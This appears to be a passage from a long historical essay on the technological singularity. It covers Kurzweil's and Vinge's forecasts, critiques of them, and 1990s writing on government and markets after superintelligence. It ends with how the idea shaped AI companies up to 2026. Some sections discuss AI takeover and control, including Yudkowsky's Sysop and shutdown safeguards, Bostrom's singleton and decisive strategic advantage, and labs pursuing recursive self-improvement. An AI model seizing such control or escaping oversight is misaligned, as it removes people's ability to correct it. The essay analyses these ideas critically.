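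Kurzweil knew that no single technology improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, and he argued that pressure to find a replacement builds as the curve levels off. Computing had moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and the overall trend had continued through every change. He also thought the exponential itself was speeding up, because a successful industry attracts more money. But he found a true mathematical singularity unlikely, since he could not see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. He preferred an equation in which the doubling time keeps shrinking but the result stays finite.

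In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used the law to predict dates. He estimated the brain's power at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. He thought brain scans would yield working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. With both the hardware and the models, he predicted, a machine would by 2029 pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone.

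Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by extending the same curve. By the mid-2040s, he projected, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, the combined power of ten billion human brains. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would buy a billion times that much each year. He set the singularity in 2045 because he thought an increase of that size would transform human life. He expected people to share in it by merging with the machines.

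To go from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ in 25 years, computing power per dollar has to double every nine months. It has grown much more slowly. In late 2020 Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card with a list price of $699, did about 3 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, or about 4 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Kurzweil's figure is more than 200 times higher. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), found that the performance per dollar of such chips doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, $1,000 would buy computing power equal to Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain in about 2040, and for ten billion brains in the 2120s. AI chips also do less precise arithmetic much faster, which narrows the gap with Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ but doesn't close it.

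Kurzweil's dates could still prove right even though his price curve did not, because AI developers spent far more on each system and found better algorithms. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both 2029 and 2045. If the 2029 prediction comes true, it will largely be because of the higher spending and better algorithms, which his calculation left out.

### Ceilings and the complexity brake

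The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled a list of historical milestones that Kurzweil used in his book, but he rejected Kurzweil's conclusion. "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential," he wrote. Real growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential only in its early part.

Early measurements of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling, are hard to distinguish from those of an exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but has a ceiling of 1,000. After seven years it has reached 114, compared with 128 for an exponential. After ten years the figures are about 506 and 1,024, and after thirteen they are 891 and 8,192. Kurzweil thought that exponential growth had a "knee" where it began to soar. Modis answered that if the curve was an S, a quantity at the knee would grow only about a hundredfold more.

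Modis was surely right that computing has a ceiling, and Kurzweil agreed. They disagreed about where it was, and fitting an S-curve to the early part of the data provides very little information about its location. Kurzweil calculated that the physical limit lay trillions of times beyond what he needed. His claim that a new technology always arrives in time to replace the old one is harder to defend. He expected integrated circuits to slow by about 2020 and thought that carbon nanotubes would probably replace them, but AI still runs on silicon chips.

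Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster hardware is useless without software, and that software as capable as a person would require a scientific understanding of how the mind works. Such understanding does not grow exponentially, they said, because the further scientists look into a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more elaborate their theories have to become. They called this the "complexity brake".

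Vinge had sketched a mathematical version in his 2005 talk, suggesting that the most software can achieve might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential progress in chips would then bring only linear progress in software, much as it did in chess ratings.

Kurzweil replied to Allen that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because the genome contains the instructions for growing it. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that roughly half of that is for the brain, which makes the brain's share smaller than many commercial programs. He also denied that software lagged behind hardware. He pointed out that computers had become about 43 million times faster at one standard planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

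The point about algorithms is strong, though it comes from a problem that mathematicians could define exactly. The genome argument is weaker, since a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out, and these ones work only inside a living cell. The complexity brake may well hold for neuroscience, but AI turned out to depend on neuroscience much less than either man assumed. By 2024 neuroscientists had mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 nerve cells, but were nowhere near a working model of a human one. Engineers had meanwhile trained large networks on text, without a theory of the mind, to produce language models that write, program and solve mathematical problems.

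### The record of AI forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the forecast. They also reported that experts' predictions closely resembled both those of non-experts and those that had already failed. One of the failures was Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could.

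The comparison with non-experts is invalid. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported in 2016 that it rested on a spreadsheet error, and that Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The forecasts that made the singularity famous fit the clustering well. Moravec looked 22 years ahead in 1988, and Kurzweil looked 24 years ahead in 2005 to the first of his dates, 2029. The middle of Vinge's window was also about 24 years away when he wrote. A date twenty-odd years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to interest an audience but won't be tested soon. That is a reason to distrust the reasoning behind a date, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. Kurzweil deserves some credit for keeping to 2029 since 1999, as the time remaining shrank from thirty years to three.

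### Where the dates stand in late 2026

Vinge's window has four years left. Whether current forecasts support him or Kurzweil depends heavily on which event they predict. In its list of questions on artificial general intelligence (July 2026), the forecasting site Metaculus had separate estimates for a weak and a strong form. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more demanding standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

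| Forecast | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | 2029 | A machine of human-level intelligence passes the Turing test |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | 2045 | A profound transformation of human life as people merge with machines |
| Metaculus, weak form | August 2028 | One system passes a conversation test, two written tests and a video game |
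| Metaculus, strong form | October 2032 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AI outdoes nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |

Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls between the two Metaculus dates, so it no longer looks eccentric. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, which makes the test much harder than most experiments, where they chat for only a few minutes.

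The institute's dates look far less favourable to him, and they slightly understate the doubt because they apply only if most of the panel come to agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, and counting the other 20 per cent would push the middle estimate later. But the institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

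None of these current questions is about the singularity itself. Vinge's prediction requires AI that surpasses human level, so it is harder to meet than Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, and a forecaster who expects the strong Metaculus system in 2032 should expect Vinge's date to be wrong. Some people in the industry say that the singularity has already begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is close to Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change. Vinge made the much larger claim that minds greater than human would be driving progress.

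Even if a machine matched people in every respect in 2029, Vinge and Kurzweil would disagree about how soon the singularity would follow. Vinge thought the world might change beyond recognition within a month or two, or even a day or two, because the machine would start work on its successor. Kurzweil allowed sixteen years, because his date for the singularity depends on how much computing power the world can buy.

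## Early claims about the end of government and markets, 1991–2006

Vinge and Kurzweil wrote far more about when the singularity would arrive than about who would be in charge afterwards. Other writers took up that question in the 1990s and disagreed. Some expected the state to fade away and markets to remain, others wanted a single machine to take over much of the work of politics, and one philosopher thought the market was already a self-improving machine.

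### Vinge, the Extropians and the stateless market

Vinge had described a society without a state years before his NASA essay. In his story *The Ungoverned* (1985), the people of a future Kansas buy protection from competing police companies, much as the economist David Friedman had proposed in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973). When a neighbouring republic invades, a heavily armed farmer plays a large part in stopping its army. The story has no superhuman machines. Its people can do without a state because a single household can afford advanced weapons that hold off tanks.

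In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a novel in the same series, travellers arrive after the singularity to find the Earth empty, and they never learn for certain where everyone went. The stateless market in Vinge's fiction therefore belongs to the years before the singularity, and he left what followed unexplained. He did speculate about the world after the singularity in a 1996 essay for a science fiction convention, using the business corporation as one of his models. Corporations compete, but the losers' knowledge usually survives, and firms often merge and split. He imagined superhuman minds doing the same. A market could hardly survive this unchanged, because a contract needs two parties who stay separate long enough to carry it out.

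The Extropians were more confident that markets would last. The philosopher Max More and Tom Bell, later a law professor, had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the mailing list formed around it. In 1991 the magazine published More's *Order Without Orderers* and Bell's *Privately Produced Law*. Early versions of the movement's principles included "spontaneous order", the idea, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that order can arise from many people's choices without anyone designing it.

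Broadly, they argued that prices and customs use more knowledge than any planner could collect, and that a slow central authority gets more wrong as technology changes faster. Encryption and digital money would let people trade where no official could see them, making taxes hard to collect. People would then buy protection and dispute resolution from whoever provided them best, and the state would lose its purpose.

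Damien Sullivan argued in an exchange on the Extropians' list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) that Western markets and firms were already superhuman minds, because they produce things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person can fully understand. In his view, language, money, writing and law had already brought about the singularity.

The Extropians argued that the state is too slow and that private suppliers outperform it. This conclusion depends on the part of the fourth premise about government and does not require superintelligence. The weak step is from encryption to the end of taxation, because a government that cannot see bank balances can still tax houses, factories and people. Private protection also depends on defence staying cheap. If military strength comes to depend on who owns the most computing power, the largest company can defeat the others and become a state. Max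 More seems to have become more cautious about the slogan "spontaneous order", since the 1998 version of the principles replaced it with "open society".

### Nick Land and capitalism as machine intelligence

Nick Land, then a philosopher at the University of Warwick, also expected markets to outlast politics, but he did not expect people to benefit. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from its enemy's resources. *Meltdown*, which he presented in 1994, begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity" and contains the line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

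Land wrote in a style closer to science fiction than to philosophy, so any reconstruction involves some guesswork. He seems to argue that competition forces firms to reinvest their profits in whatever makes production more effective. Better machines bring more profit, which pays for better machines. Nobody directs this process, and a firm that drops out on moral grounds loses its customers to one that stays in. Once firms can buy intelligence as they buy steel, the process depends less and less on human judgement. Governments try to regain control, but they react slowly and rely on the wealth it creates.

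This account keeps the second premise, that improvements feed back into further improvement, but applies it to the whole economy instead of the laboratory. It doesn't require a machine that matches a human researcher. In this account, government becomes too slow, and markets keep running without most humans.

Competition explains why a single firm finds it hard to opt out. It does not show that capitalism has aims of its own, or that customers' wishes have stopped mattering, because a factory whose products nobody wants still closes. The growth of government under two centuries of industrial capitalism also counts against Land's argument. Government spending in rich countries rose from about an eighth of national income before the First World War to more than two-fifths by the mid-1990s. Land could answer that the decisive change comes only when machines replace human labour, but that makes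 his claim a forecast about AI, for which he gave little evidence.

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky also expected machines to escape human direction unless someone designed them very carefully. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the design features he thought would make an AI benevolent. In writing from this period, he called one possible result the "Sysop scenario", after the system operator who runs a shared computer.

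In the Sysop scenario, a superintelligence would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a shared computer, where users can do what they like with their own files but cannot delete someone else's. People could do as they wished with themselves and their property, but the Sysop would block any act that harmed another person without their consent. This would prevent assaults from happening at all, rather than relying on police who mostly arrive afterward.

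Government would be obsolete in this scenario because a machine would do its job better and no government could overrule the machine. Both reasons depend on the third premise, that AI comes to exceed the abilities of all humanity together. Markets could continue, and might work better, since nobody could steal or break into a warehouse. But even with perfect enforcement, someone would have to decide what to enforce, such as whether smoke drifting over a fence counts as harm or whether a misleading advertisement makes a sale invalid. Legislatures and courts spend much of their time on such questions.

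In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that Yudkowsky's institute had made a fundamental error by leaving politics out altogether. He quoted the institute's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be completely unworkable, and its view that regulation was unnecessary. Even if Congress regulated as badly as the institute feared, that would not give a private laboratory the authority to choose everyone's future.

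### Coherent extrapolated volition

A year later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* a way for the machine to get its rules from humanity instead of from its programmers. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would carry out his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a volition means predicting that choice, and the result is coherent if many people's volitions agree.

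The procedure has four steps:

1. The machine models people's minds and predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together.
2. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. Some wishes are close to random, some contradict one another, and some are so remote from a person's present thinking that the person could not understand them.
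3. It looks for agreement among the predicted wishes. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a slight and confused preference of 60 per cent.
4. It asks what system people would want in its place, and replaces itself with that.

Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point, and he wrote that humanity might use it to choose another superintelligence, a legislative procedure or a constitution. He also allowed that humanity might give up private property. The proposal therefore doesn't predict whether government and markets would survive, because that would depend on a machine's estimate of what people would decide.

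The essay proposes several safeguards. The machine would need much less agreement to prevent something than to do something. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down. The programmers could switch it off before the final launch but not steer it, because steering would amount to taking over the world. If they disliked the result, they could try a different definition of what humanity wants, but Yudkowsky thought they should make no more than about three attempts. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Later, once people had become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, they would decide by direct vote.

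The Last Judge is a weaker check than it appears, because a judge who felt horror would not know whether the machine had failed or moral progress had continued. Yudkowsky expected even a very good future to horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans in 1800.

The procedure also does nothing to stop an extrapolated majority from oppressing a minority. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but he now refused to write a bill of rights into the machine. He wrote that if he set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also refused to begin by giving each person a separate wish. He argued that a collective system could later choose to become an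 individual one, but a system of separate individuals would have no way to change its own basic rules.

That reply is reasonably cautious about the programmers, but it shifts the risk to minorities. A bill of rights protects people because a majority cannot easily remove it. Under Yudkowsky's procedure, a minority would have to hope that people become kinder when they are better informed.

Democratic government also gives citizens a way to contradict those who claim to know what they want. Yudkowsky accepted this for human politics, where he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred objected. He made an exception for a machine because he expected it to predict people far more reliably and to have no desire for power. The argument that it would outperform a legislature therefore depends on both the third premise and a solution to the problem of controlling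 such a machine. In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky recommends the procedure only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

He treated the details as provisional. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that its rules for weighing agreement might make the starting system too hard to replace, and he added a note calling the text already obsolete.

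### Why a singleton could be a democracy

The Sysop and the extrapolating machine would both be singletons, as *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) used the term. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published the paper in a journal in 2006. Under his definition, the agency at the top had to be safe from any challenger and control the major features of its territory, including taxation.

This definition leaves open what the agency consists of and how it makes decisions. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could all qualify. France is a rough model on a smaller scale. Its citizens vote, disagree and run competing businesses, but no region or company can overrule the national government within its borders. If a government of that kind covered the whole Earth and had no rival within reach, it would be a singleton. The United Nations is not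 one, because it cannot tax anyone and five of its members can veto action by the Security Council. Bostrom also allowed for a singleton without a central office, in which everyone followed a moral code that rewarded compliance.

Bostrom grouped such different arrangements together because all of them could solve problems that separate powers cannot. Two rival states may both want to end an arms race, yet neither dares to stop first. A single authority above them could make both stop. But if that authority adopted a ruinous policy, people could not emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour, as they can when one country goes wrong, and no other country could overtake it. With good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last forever.

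A singleton would leave today's national governments powerless against one actor, though markets could continue if that actor permitted them. This conclusion depends on the part of the fourth premise about dispersed power, and an intelligence explosion is only one way for power to become concentrated. Bostrom thought that an agency with a large enough lead in AI or molecular manufacturing could stop others from catching up, and he later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. He also thought states might form a singleton by agreement, perhaps after a terrible war.

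Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because people had moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and then international organisations. The trend is less clear over the past century, when empires broke up and the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 192 in 2006. This shows that political units can become smaller while technology advances, though it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim, which was about the very long run. He acknowledged that encryption, on which the Extropians relied, might make some kinds of singleton harder to establish.

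### The 1998 comments on Vinge

Several of these writers had already argued about such outcomes in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians' list.

A superintelligence that wanted to change the world, More objected, would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and it would have to wait for the results of experiments. It would therefore join the existing economy and work largely at that economy's pace, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for productivity to show an apparent gain.

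The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford likewise thought that people who moved ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge answered that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure. The disagreement is mainly about how long that would take. If the machines needed human suppliers for twenty years, courts and regulators would have that long to bargain with them, but More's objection would be much weaker if the dependence lasted only two months.

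Sandberg doubted that one group could use a new technology to dominate the rest. The group would need to be far ahead, able to detect rivals, and willing to act even if desperate opponents struck back. Its technology would also have to be impossible to resist, even by hiding. He gave nuclear weapons as an example of a technology that had failed this test. Only the United States had them from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. He also thought that a small group would struggle to get ahead in every field because it would lack the specialists. This second objection would be much weaker if the group could make its own artificial specialists.

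Other critics attacked Vinge's claim that nobody could know anything about a world with superhuman minds. Bostrom said that if people believed this, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. He thought people could predict much about the result from the values of whoever built the machines, and that economists could partly predict how competing machines would behave. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, denied that greater intelligence had to mean political control, since Richard Feynman "never ran for President". Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they lack abstract thought altogether, and that people, who have it, could understand much about a more capable mind if someone explained it.

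These criticisms also apply to confident claims that governments and markets will end. If the world after the singularity is unknowable, nobody can know that it will have neither.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He had also come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person but would draw on extraordinary intuition. He defended only the milder claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be harder to understand than past progress.

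Vinge still thought a very sudden transition was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was that software would become too complex to manage and no singularity would occur. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. He worried most about an arms race in which two states each believed that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good.

Disappointed, Hanson complained that Vinge's singularity seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how fast they would come. This was a fair criticism of the forecast of a sudden transition, for which Vinge had offered little more than the point that machines can run simulations faster than brains.

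### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In Hanson's own account of what would follow, markets survive but ordinary wages do not. His *If Uploads Come First* (1994), another article in *Extropy*, supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. They would not need to understand how the mind works, so the technology could arrive before anyone knew how to design an AI.

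Cheap copying would push down wages. If a copied programmer costs $10,000 a year in hardware and electricity, and employers pay $100,000 for the same work, anyone who runs another copy gains $90,000 a year. People would keep adding copies until competition pushed the wage down to about $10,000. If the cost of computing then halved, the wage would fall to about $5,000. Economists call this a subsistence wage because it covers only what the worker needs to keep going. Human wages have usually risen above that level in the industrial age, partly because the economy has grown faster than the population. A new human worker takes about twenty years to raise, whereas a copy of a trained one might take an hour to make.

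A human programmer could not live on $5,000 a year in most rich countries. People who owned shares or land could still become very rich, because the economy would be growing quickly. People with only their labour to sell would need help from relatives, charities or the state. A government could keep wages up by restricting copying, but it would lose business to any country that did not. The limit would therefore have to apply almost everywhere, which might require something close to Bostrom's singleton.

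Hanson's scenario is the clearest early example of a market that runs without most humans. It relies on the first premise but requires neither a runaway feedback loop nor a superintelligence, because copied workers can replace human ones without being any cleverer. Hanson rejects the fourth premise's claim that markets depend on human labour.

It is less clear whether people would keep their property. Hanson has argued that the copies would respect it because they would depend on the same laws to protect their own. His argument holds only if taking property from humans would make every other owner feel unsafe. Governments have often seized one group's wealth while protecting everyone else's, and humans who produced almost nothing would be easy to single out.

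### Growth modes and the next doubling

Hanson also tried to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted their population data with a single hyperbola, but Hanson used three exponentials, which he called modes. Growth is steady within each mode and jumps to a much faster rate when the next begins, so the curve never reaches infinity.

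| Mode | Time for world output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times faster |
| Next mode, if the jump is of similar size | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times faster |

The last row comes from dividing 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by 144 and by 246, which gives 16 days and a little over 9 days respectively. The 6.3 years is the model's figure for industry at full speed, which the world has not reached. World output, growing at 3.5 per cent a year, actually doubles about every 20 years, and the same jumps would cut that to between 30 and 51 days.

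Past growth modes each multiplied world output a few hundred times, which takes about eight doublings. At 16 days each, these would take a little over four months. No human legislature could keep up with an economy that grew 250-fold during one parliamentary session, although copied officials could run as fast as copied workers. Hanson had doubted Vinge's forecast of very rapid change, yet he arrived at something almost as fast from economic history. He and Vinge still disagreed about the cause. In Hanson's model the whole world economy speeds up together, whereas Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson on this in 2008, expected one machine to outpace the rest of the economy.

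The evidence for a third jump is thin, because the record contains only two earlier ones and the figures for hunting societies are guesses based on population size. The curve doesn't show that a third jump must happen, or that it would be as large as the others. Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

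## The singularity as a reason to found institutes and companies, 2000–2026

Belief in a coming intelligence explosion led people to found a research institute in 2000, and later helped lead to the founding of some of the companies that now build the most capable AI. Emails, founding statements and participants' accounts document part of this influence. In other cases, a company's aims only resemble the older idea, and its founders could have arrived at them independently.

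### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. That same year, he wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* that a Singularitarian thinks the singularity can happen by non-mystical means, expects it to benefit the world and works to bring it about.

The institute's first aim was to build a superintelligence quickly. It planned a "seed AI", a program that would understand its own code well enough to start improving itself. It began work on a programming language for it, Flare, but soon dropped the language. The hurry made sense because Yudkowsky assumed at the time that a mind much more intelligent than any person's would also know better what was right. On that assumption, a superintelligence could be trusted to end disease and poverty, and about 150,000 people would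 die for each day of delay.

Within eight months he had begun to doubt that assumption. Intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are, so a machine could be brilliant at chemistry and have no goal of keeping people alive. He still wanted to build the first superintelligence, but he now thought its makers had to give it the right aims first. *Creating Friendly AI* was his first long attempt to explain how. The institute gradually became a small research group on the dangers of AI, and in 2013 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

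### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind

The institute affected the industry more by introducing people to one another than by writing software. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, became one of the institute's main donors. In 2006 he and Kurzweil helped it launch the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference first held at Stanford University. The speakers included doubters, such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. After the 2012 Summit the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded.

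Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, when they were looking for money to start DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors then wanted to fund research on human-level AI with no product in sight. By his own account, Hassabis went to the Summit to meet Thiel and expected to get only a minute with him, so he talked about chess instead of his business plan. Thiel's venture fund later invested about £1.4 million. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* both credit Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind with Thiel.

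Legg has said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) helped persuade him that human-level AI might arrive by about 2028. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), ended by urging people to prepare for such machines, and a Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. In 2011 he named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century".

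It is harder to tell where Hassabis got his ideas. According to Fortune, his aim in 2010 was solving intelligence "and then using it to solve everything else". This sounds very like Good's idea of a last invention, but Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a games designer and a neuroscientist, and he could easily have arrived at it himself. DeepMind's early research also drew little on the institute's work. Its programs learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, a method that came from academic work on reinforcement learning.

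### OpenAI and Anthropic

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Fortune links the sale to Elon Musk and Sam Altman's decision to work together. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a second post, he suggested that regulators might require a person to approve each round of improvement in any self-improving software. In May he wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

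Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI that December. OpenAI's announcement said that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put everyone's interests above its own. The announcement did not mention an intelligence explosion, but the founders were discussing one within weeks. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, emailed colleagues about an article warning that if OpenAI published everything, a careless group with enough hardware could use its work to set off a "hard takeoff", a very fast passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

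In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They feared that the control Musk wanted over the company could make him such a dictator. Their fear was close to Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton, and it shows that the founders took the idea seriously when they argued about who should run the company.

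Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, as The Spectator notes. He was partly teasing, since the same 2023 post said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate the work he wanted to stop. Altman's emails to Musk are better evidence because they date from the period, although he was trying to recruit Musk, who already feared AI, and may have written with that in mind.

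The idea influenced Anthropic less directly. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and has said that Yudkowsky's essays drew him into the subject in 2009. But in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained its founding mainly by the steady improvement of AI models as developers used more computing power, and by the belief that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, neither of which requires an intelligence explosion. In an essay of October 2024, Amodei rejected the idea of "the Singularity", by which he meant a world transformed within seconds or days, because experiments, hardware and human institutions take time.

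### "It will be built anyway"

Altman's email to Musk briefly makes an argument that all these organisations have used in some form: if superhuman AI is coming regardless, careful people should build it first. In its 2026 constitution, which describes how its AI model Claude should behave, Anthropic calls its own position a "calculated bet" of this kind.

1. Someone will build superhuman AI fairly soon, whatever any one careful group does.
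2. Those who build it first will have a large influence on what happens next.
3. The careful group will stay more careful than its rivals, even after it has taken investors' money.
4. By joining in, it will not increase the danger more than its care reduces it.

The idea of an intelligence explosion mainly supports the second premise. If a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, it would matter enormously who came first, but if rivals could always catch up, a careful group might do as much good by developing safety methods for others to use. Altman offers no support for the third premise in his email, where he says only that the builder should not be Google.

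Critics reply that people who act on this argument create the race they fear. Worry about Google's control of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI, and disagreement within OpenAI helped produce Anthropic, so the field gained two more competitors. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried their own products. The first premise can then become true because people believe it, just as depositors can cause a bank run by withdrawing their savings because they expect others to. OpenAI acknowledged the danger in its 2018 charter, where it promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

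Defenders answer that the race would have happened anyway. Google, Facebook and Baidu were all hiring AI researchers before OpenAI existed, and a team at Google developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to improve translation. Defenders also argue that a careful company can set an example. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. After Anthropic published rules in 2023 for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. The first argument is convincing that the technology would have arrived anyway, but much less convincing that it would have arrived as soon. ChatGPT almost certainly brought forward a lot of investment, which left less time for work on safety.

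Invented numbers can illustrate what the fourth premise requires. Suppose a careless laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful laboratory enters the race and wins half the time, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both laboratories skip tests, adding seven percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 22 per cent, which is higher than if the careful laboratory had stayed out. An increase of five points would leave the risk at the original 20 per cent. Nobody has measured either the benefit of care or the risk added by haste, and the people who founded these companies were those who judged the benefit to be larger.

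### How executives describe it now

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June, Altman (2025) declared that the singularity was under way. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, adding that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. Vinge's event horizon ruled out prediction, but Altman went on to forecast systems that could find novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027.

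Altman's evidence for a takeoff was that scientists said AI had made them two or three times as productive, and that AI researchers could use the same help to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" but conceded that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He described the singularity as a smooth exponential, as he did again in July 2026. This claim is much weaker than Good's, and it does not imply that institutions would become obsolete. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thought a richer society could afford new policies in response. He wanted superintelligence to be cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controlled it.

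Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media about the event horizon claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

Google's leaders have also adopted this vocabulary. Hassabis told the company's developer conference in May 2026 that people would look back on this period as "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to *Google talks 'singularity' while scaling up agentic AI for enterprises* (2026). In October Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, and that researchers were working with the current Gemini model to develop the next one. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* contrasted Brin's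 remark with a more cautious one from Google's chief executive.

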